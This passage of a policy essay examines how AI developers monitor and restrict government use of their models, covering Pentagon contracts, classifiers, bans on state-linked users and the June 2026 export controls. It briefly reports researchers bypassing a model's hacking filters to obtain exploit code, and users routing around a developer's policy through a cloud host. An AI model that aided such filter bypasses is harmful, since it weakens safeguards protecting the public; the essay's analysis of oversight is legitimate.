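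The government's lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was final. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. It is unclear from this evidence which account is right. If OpenAI is right, a supplier can bargain away a term it dislikes. If the clause survived in any form, the Pentagon had a contractual reason to complain whenever OpenAI's safeguards worked.

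### Testing OpenAI's safeguards

A safeguard needs to let OpenAI detect or stop a prohibited use, and the public can rely on it only if outsiders can check that it does. The table applies these tests to what OpenAI has published.

| Safeguard | Can OpenAI see the use? | Can OpenAI stop it? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | Only if it can read the traffic | It keeps the models off weapons in the field | No |
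| Classifiers | Yes, by its own account | Unclear; it has not said whether they block requests | No |
| Cleared staff | Only the work they are shown or that a classifier flags | Unclear | No; the staff must keep classified information secret |
| Contract limits | No | Only by complaining or suing once it has evidence | Partly; OpenAI published excerpts |
| Right to end the agreement | No | Yes, if it can prove a violation | Probably, since the loss of a supplier would be hard to hide |

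Most of this depends on the classifiers, because people could read only a fraction of the traffic. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, handled tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. Even 20 million would be about 130,000 a day, and reading them all at one a minute would take about 280 people working eight hours a day. Classified traffic may be much lighter, but cleared researchers would still need software to pick out which prompts to read.

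OpenAI has not disclosed who receives the classifiers' alerts, whether OpenAI's researchers can read the prompts that trigger them, or who operates the cloud servers. If only the Pentagon receives the alerts, OpenAI's arrangement would resemble Claude Gov's monitor much more closely than the company's statement implies.

OpenAI has the right to end the agreement, but it would lose the contract and its view of the military's work. It has also seen what happened to Anthropic after a public dispute. The Pentagon now has several suppliers and could carry on with another model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on classified networks, who said that swapping models is simple, although rebuilding the work around them takes longer.

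### Google's reported terms

Google has published no contract text. The main account of its agreement comes from the technology publication The Information, which relied on an unnamed source. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full terms are classified. Many other outlets repeated The Information's report, so their articles add little evidence. However, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the "all lawful use" standard through its own source.

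Three reported terms of Google's agreement matter most for control. Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. It has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Pentagon should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

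The last of these could permit mass surveillance as long as an official supervised it, because its condition about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. Google's public statement uses nearly the same phrase and is ambiguous in the same way.

The veto clause does not expressly stop Google from objecting to an unlawful use. But Google would first have to learn of the use, and no reported term gives it access to the Pentagon's prompts. It would then have to persuade the Pentagon, whose lawyers would presumably have already approved the operation. The term on filters weakens the only technical safeguard that could work without Google seeing anything. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its safety systems, which is why Axios called Google's contract reportedly more permissive.

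Google can still decide what to build. In February, according to Tom's Hardware, it pulled out of a Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal kept Google's staff from designing the swarms, but it does not limit how the military uses Gemini.

### xAI and the other suppliers

Even less is public about xAI's agreement. A defence official confirmed it to Axios, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment. Neither account mentions any safeguards that xAI kept. xAI may have kept some, but outsiders have no basis for assuming so.

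On 1 May the Pentagon announced that it had agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them:

- SpaceX, which now includes xAI
- OpenAI
- Google
- Nvidia
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

Some reports list seven companies because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements cover networks for secret and top secret work, but DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had permission to operate on them (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, according to Warren. MeriTalk reported that by Judge Lin's ruling in August, Michael was saying that the Pentagon was deploying OpenAI's models and Gemini across its classified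 networks.

The eight companies differ in the kind of control they could lose. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are cloud hosts. Michael said the new suppliers included providers of open-source models, which the Pentagon could run without the developer's involvement.

Cloud hosts can also create a way around a developer's rules. TechRadar reports that when OpenAI's policy prohibited military use, the Pentagon used its models through Microsoft's Azure service, where the policy did not apply. Microsoft now has its own classified agreement. OpenAI has not said publicly whether its red lines would bind the Pentagon if it used the same models through Microsoft.

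### The companies' case

OpenAI mainly argues that an elected government, acting under the law, should decide how its military uses AI. The company wrote in principles published in July that its role was to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also backs legislation on the riskiest military uses. A company with unelected executives has a weak claim to overrule a commander on a lawful operation, and the commander cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that might try to.

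OpenAI also argues that safeguards are more likely if careful companies take part. It says it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. The surveillance amendment supports this argument, since OpenAI got stronger wording within days of signing, when the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude. But OpenAI had first signed without that wording, which suggests that public pressure also contributed to the change.

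Google said it was part of a broad group of companies supporting national security. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "necessary and, frankly, inevitable". She thinks access to several models will help military staff notice each one's mistakes, a safeguard that does not depend on any developer.

### Objections

The democratic argument would be stronger if lawmakers could read the contracts. Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about their terms except the "lawful operational use" standard. She requested the full text and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic. Congress is also part of the elected government, and it can't tell whether the law needs changing if it can't see the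 terms.

More than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai in a letter to refuse classified work, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The newsletter Memorandum reports that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and dates the letter to the day before Google's Pentagon deal. The employees argued that Google could not prevent misuse on networks that are "by definition opaque".

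The employees' argument fits Google's reported terms well. It is weaker against OpenAI, which says it has security-cleared staff and working classifiers inside the network. But their point about outsiders still applies to OpenAI, because a cleared researcher who saw a violation could not lawfully describe it to the press.

According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The contract's reported use of "should not" supports his criticism, since a lawyer could read the phrase as a statement of intent. Only the full text could show whether another clause makes it binding.

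Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the released contracts cast doubt on the companies' red lines. All four 2025 agreements, including Anthropic's, mention refining models for "autonomous systems". That phrase also covers unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't prove that any company agreed to build weapons. The contracts better support her wider point that the companies are partners in the work they say they will police. Under the agreements, company engineers and policy experts run simulated exercises with the Pentagon and advise it on strategy.

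Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related conflict of interest, which is that the contracts pay the companies to forecast the risks of their own products. She would rather have independent assessors do it. Assessors with clearances could in principle also check OpenAI's claims about its classifiers without publishing anything secret.

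### Enforcement so far

Neither the companies' statements nor the press coverage of these agreements describes OpenAI, Google or xAI blocking a Pentagon request, suspending a military office or threatening to leave over misuse. The closest public example among the eight suppliers is Microsoft's action against Israel's defence ministry, which used Azure under ordinary commercial terms.

The Pentagon may have kept to the limits, or the companies may have missed violations or settled a dispute privately. OpenAI said it did not expect the government to break the contract, and it has not promised to tell the public if that happens. Details of a violation on a classified network would probably be classified too.

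## Why bans reach some governments and not others

Anthropic banned an operator working for Emirati officials, and Microsoft disabled services used by an allied army. Nobody has reported a developer doing the same to a Pentagon office. Technology, contracts, politics, money and what the companies choose to publish could each explain the difference.

| Government and user | Route of access | Who ran the model or service | Did the company see the use? | Who detected it | What the company cut | What it left in place |
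|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: cyber police and state security | Ordinary accounts | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | The accounts | The bureau's manual on using AI |
| China: police-linked user attacking Japan's prime minister | Ordinary account | OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI | The account | The campaign, which went ahead without ChatGPT |
| Iran: two security units | Ordinary accounts | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | 16 accounts | The Arman case system and finished tools |
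| Russia: GTG-20006 | Ordinary accounts | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | The accounts | Malware, stolen files and ways back into networks |
| Mali: consultant for state intelligence | Ordinary account | Anthropic; the agency runs the finished platform | The design work only | Anthropic | The account | The platform |
| Emirates: operator working for officials | Ordinary account | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | The operator's access | Fake influencer accounts; other Emirati customers |
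| Israel: Unit 8200 | Separate area of Azure, on standard terms | Microsoft | Spending, but not content | Journalists and their sources | Some storage and AI services | Most services to the defence ministry |
| United States: Pentagon, Claude Gov | Dedicated deployment | The Pentagon and its contractors | No | No reported breach | Nothing | Installed copies, until the Pentagon removed them |
| United States: Pentagon, OpenAI | Dedicated deployment in the cloud | Not public | OpenAI says it can | No reported breach | Nothing | Everything |

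Companies and journalists chose which of these cases to make public, so the sample is not representative. A single case that doesn't fit an explanation can show that the explanation is incomplete, but nine cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters.

### Where the model runs

To ban a user, a company needs a way to cut off access and a reason to do so. An ordinary account provides both, because every request goes through the company's own servers. With Claude Gov, Anthropic had neither. If this is the whole explanation, the customer's nationality is irrelevant, and Anthropic would have just as little control over a copy of Claude that a Chinese ministry ran on its own servers.

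The Malian platform kept running after its designer was banned, which supports this view. If the police teams described in the Takaichi case really ran Chinese models on their own machines, no developer could have stopped them either. The Pentagon is unusual because a leading American developer delivered a model to it on those terms.

The Unit 8200 case fits this explanation worst, and it suggests that hosting matters more than visibility. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services based on newspaper reports and its own billing records, without opening the unit's files. A company can therefore act without seeing the misuse itself if it runs the servers and someone else supplies the evidence. If journalists had published equally detailed evidence about Claude Gov, Anthropic could have complained, sued or withheld the next version, but the installed copy would have kept working.

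OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is also an awkward case, because OpenAI says it can see how its models are used there and has working filters, but it has not reported any enforcement.

Where a model runs is also a choice. Secrecy explains part of it, since the Pentagon would hardly send classified prompts to a company's ordinary servers. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Much of the work of Congress and the courts is not classified. If their copies are set up like the Pentagon's, Anthropic gave up the ability to see how they are used for reasons other than military secrecy. Governments that Anthropic bars from its services cannot negotiate such an arrangement, so their officials have to use ordinary accounts,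 where Anthropic can catch them.

### What the customer may do

A company normally bans a user for breaking its rules, and some allied agencies have negotiated different rules. The difference is clearest in hacking. The Russian group GTG-20006 violated Anthropic's rules by using Claude to break into foreign ministries and intelligence bodies. The policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, so an American military unit that used Claude Gov to break into a foreign ministry might have stayed within its contract. Even if Anthropic had seen every prompt and enforced both sets of rules perfectly, it would have banned only the Russian group.

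Any favouritism would then lie in who gets an exception. Anthropic's criteria are reasonable, but it applies them itself and in private.

Commercial Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a milder restriction than a ban. The agency could ask Anthropic to change the limit, while the Chinese police student had to find a way around it.

Israel's experience also fits, since its defence ministry had accepted Microsoft's ordinary terms and the alliance did not protect Unit 8200.

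The contractual explanation fails for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon never permitted. If either happened, Anthropic failed to act because it could not see it happening.

### What a home government can do in return

In the Emirati case, Anthropic publicly accused officials of a US partner government. This is the clearest counterexample to the common suspicion that American companies ban America's enemies and spare its friends.

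A narrower version of the argument concerns only a developer's home government. The Emirates can withdraw investment and Israel can move its data to Amazon, but only Washington can exclude an American company from federal work, threaten to compel it to supply a product, or restrict whom it may serve. Anthropic had already faced the first two measures when the government imposed the third in June 2026.

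### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger filters against hacking requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

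Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two competing accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks claimed the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

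Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests to defend itself, but it also reported that Commerce's own AI testing centre had examined the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The centre could easily have contradicted that claim.

The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, without first consulting the public, that it needs a licence. The department has done this for sales of advanced chips to China. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

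It is doubtful whether this power covers a chatbot. A person who uses Fable never receives its weights, and Rozenshtein notes that export rules have traditionally not covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce restricted the models themselves without specifying any dangerous outputs. The letter nonetheless threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported, and Anthropic complied within hours.

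The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

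### Punishment or security measure?

Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some in the industry saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Defense Secretary Hegseth gave them reason to think so by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

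But there is evidence of a real security concern. Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote on X that Anthropic had invited the controls by describing its product as a munition. Commerce also lifted the controls after eighteen days, once Anthropic had made a technical fix, which would be odd if officials only wanted to hurt the company.

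Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. Both motives may have played a part. Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable may partly explain why it received an order with penalties when OpenAI received a request.

The US government took Anthropic's newest public model off the market in one evening, over a weakness that had not caused any known harm. A developer thinking about suspending an American agency may care less about the government's motive than about its demonstrated ability to do this. In March, before the government's order, Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic itself might switch off Claude during a military operation. The order barred British and Japanese users on the same terms as Chinese ones, and some European lawmakers called the government's power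 to shut down a model a "kill switch".

Anthropic's conduct is the strongest evidence against the idea that developers avoid banning the Pentagon out of fear. It refused the Pentagon's clause after Hegseth threatened the company, sued when he carried out the threat, and continued the lawsuit after the export controls. Fear of retaliation may better explain the other suppliers' conduct. OpenAI and Google accepted the "all lawful uses" standard after watching Hegseth threaten a competitor, though neither has said that the threat influenced its decision.

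### Money

OpenAI loses at most a subscription when it bans a ChatGPT user, while a defence ministry may spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies could therefore be stricter with small customers than with big ones, even if no one decides to favour a particular government.

The Pentagon contract itself, worth at most about $100 million a year, is too small to support this argument for Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue (a year's income at the current pace) at $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. The contract would have provided between 0.2% and 0.7% of that revenue. The only other federal contract Harris and Cho found in the government's spending database was worth $18,960.

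Anthropic had much more to lose from a wider conflict with Washington, which it estimated could cost it billions. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing less than two weeks before the export controls, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn suggested the controls might make investors less enthusiastic. The commercial explanation is therefore strongest when it includes political risk, because the government can threaten revenue that comes from other customers.

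Refusing the Pentagon also helped Anthropic commercially. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and May, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

Contract size does not explain the case of Unit 8200, since Microsoft disabled the services even though it had expected hundreds of millions of dollars from that work. The Emirati ban also counts against the idea that Gulf investment buys leniency, because Abu Dhabi's MGX already held a stake in Anthropic, though probably a small one.

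Money may affect how much access a company cuts off more than whether it cuts off any, since Microsoft and Anthropic both acted narrowly. But Microsoft's evidence concerned one unit and Anthropic's one operator, so these cases can't show whether the companies limited their action to protect revenue or to be fair to other users. A case in which a company had evidence against a whole ministry and had to decide whether to stop serving it would reveal more.

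### Whom the reports name

The known cases may also give a false picture of who misuses AI. Developers report only the misuse they detect and choose to disclose. Misuse on a classified network is unlikely to appear in a public report even if someone catches it. Police in a democracy could misuse a model as often as police in China do and still not appear in the published cases.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 50 agencies in barred countries and 50 in allied countries misuse a model equally often. All 50 in the barred countries use ordinary accounts, but only 5 in the allied countries do, because the other 45 have dedicated deployments. If the developer catches a fifth of the agencies on ordinary accounts, it will report 10 from barred countries and 1 from an allied country.

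Critics such as Biddle point to possible conflicts of interest, but nobody seems to have published a systematic study comparing whom threat reports name and omit across companies and governments. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report allow a small check.

| Who ran the operation | Whose interests it served | Government connection, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
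| A Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic | Russia and the local government | Russian state direction |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Russia | Work for state outlets |
| People working for three propaganda institutions | Iran | State institutions |
| The "Deadshot" operator | The Emirates | Link to government officials |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Paying customers | No evidence of government direction |
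| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Paying customers | Sought a Malaysian government contract, apparently without success |
| One person in Kenya | The governing side | No evidence of involvement |
| One person in Bangladesh | The Awami League, now out of power | No evidence of direction or funding |
| People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exile group | Opponents of Iran's government | None reported |

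Three of the four operations with a clear government connection served Russia or Iran. But Anthropic also named companies in France and Turkey, both NATO members, and a group that wants to bring down Iran's government. The Istanbul company ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, and Anthropic observed a request to give the Malaysian prime minister's account a million artificial views. Anthropic evidently doesn't limit its published cases to US adversaries, but it picked these nine for being notable, so they cannot show what it left out.

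OpenAI's stated aim of stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" may skew what it reports. Staff who search with this aim would probably find more Chinese and Russian cases, even if they treated every case they found equally.

Outside tips may add to the imbalance, because a developer that relies on partners such as Microsoft's researchers or All Eyes on Wagner will tend to find users linked to the governments those partners already follow. The Israeli case shows how much an equally detailed investigation of an ally can uncover.

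Since June, Anthropic has been committed to sharing its threat reports with US government partners before publication, as part of its cooperation after the export controls. It did not give the government a right to edit them, and the September report still accused Emirati officials. But Anthropic would need some courage to send Washington a draft about an American agency while the Commerce Department could restore the controls.

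Selective reporting doesn't explain the Claude Gov case, because Anthropic lacked the power to impose a ban there, whatever it chose to publish.

### Should elected governments get more freedom?

Some people think developers should treat elected governments differently. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, made the same case to the D.C. Circuit, arguing that decisions about war belong to "constitutionally accountable officials" and not to chief executives (*AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). When Judge Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, Michael wrote that she was trying to upend the president's role as commander in chief, according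 to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*.

On this view, it is reasonable that bans fall mostly on users working for authoritarian governments. An American whose records the Pentagon misuses can, in principle, vote the governing party out or seek help from an independent court, while a Chinese petitioner whom the police intercept can do neither. A developer's ban is a crude substitute for elections and independent courts, so it is less needed where they exist. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it considers democratic oversight before granting an exception.

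Anthropic's California lawsuit is good evidence that the checks can work, since Judge Lin struck down most of the government's measures even though officials had invoked national security.

Anthropic knew the government had acted against it because the president announced it on social media, but a person whose phone records an analyst ran through Claude Gov would get no notice. Anthropic could not tell them, because it would not know. Without a plaintiff, no court would hear the case, and voters can't punish a practice they don't know about. According to Warren, Congress had not seen the terms of the classified agreements either. In June the government would not publish the legal basis even for an order that millions of people noticed.

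Elections also protect mainly the people who can vote in them. Israel has elections and courts, but the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections. Anthropic's exceptions likewise cover intelligence on foreigners, who cannot vote in the United States. If Microsoft had deferred to Israel's elected government, it would not have taken action over the recordings.

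The argument from elections applies differently to the two uses that Anthropic refused. Anthropic objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. An election does not change a model's reliability, but an accountable official may still decide to accept the risk. Mass surveillance is a harder case because it can weaken the journalists, opponents and voters who hold the official to account. For this reason, in an essay published in January during the negotiations, Amodei called for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI within democracies.

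A company's veto has some of the same faults as weak public checks. Nobody elects its executives, they may keep a violation secret, and cancelling a contract gives no remedy to the person under surveillance. The weakness of public checks is therefore a better reason to strengthen them than to leave the decision to Anthropic or OpenAI.

The risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor may already provide part of the necessary record. An inspector or congressional committee with security clearances could use the scores to choose which prompts to examine, without giving any company a say in military operations.
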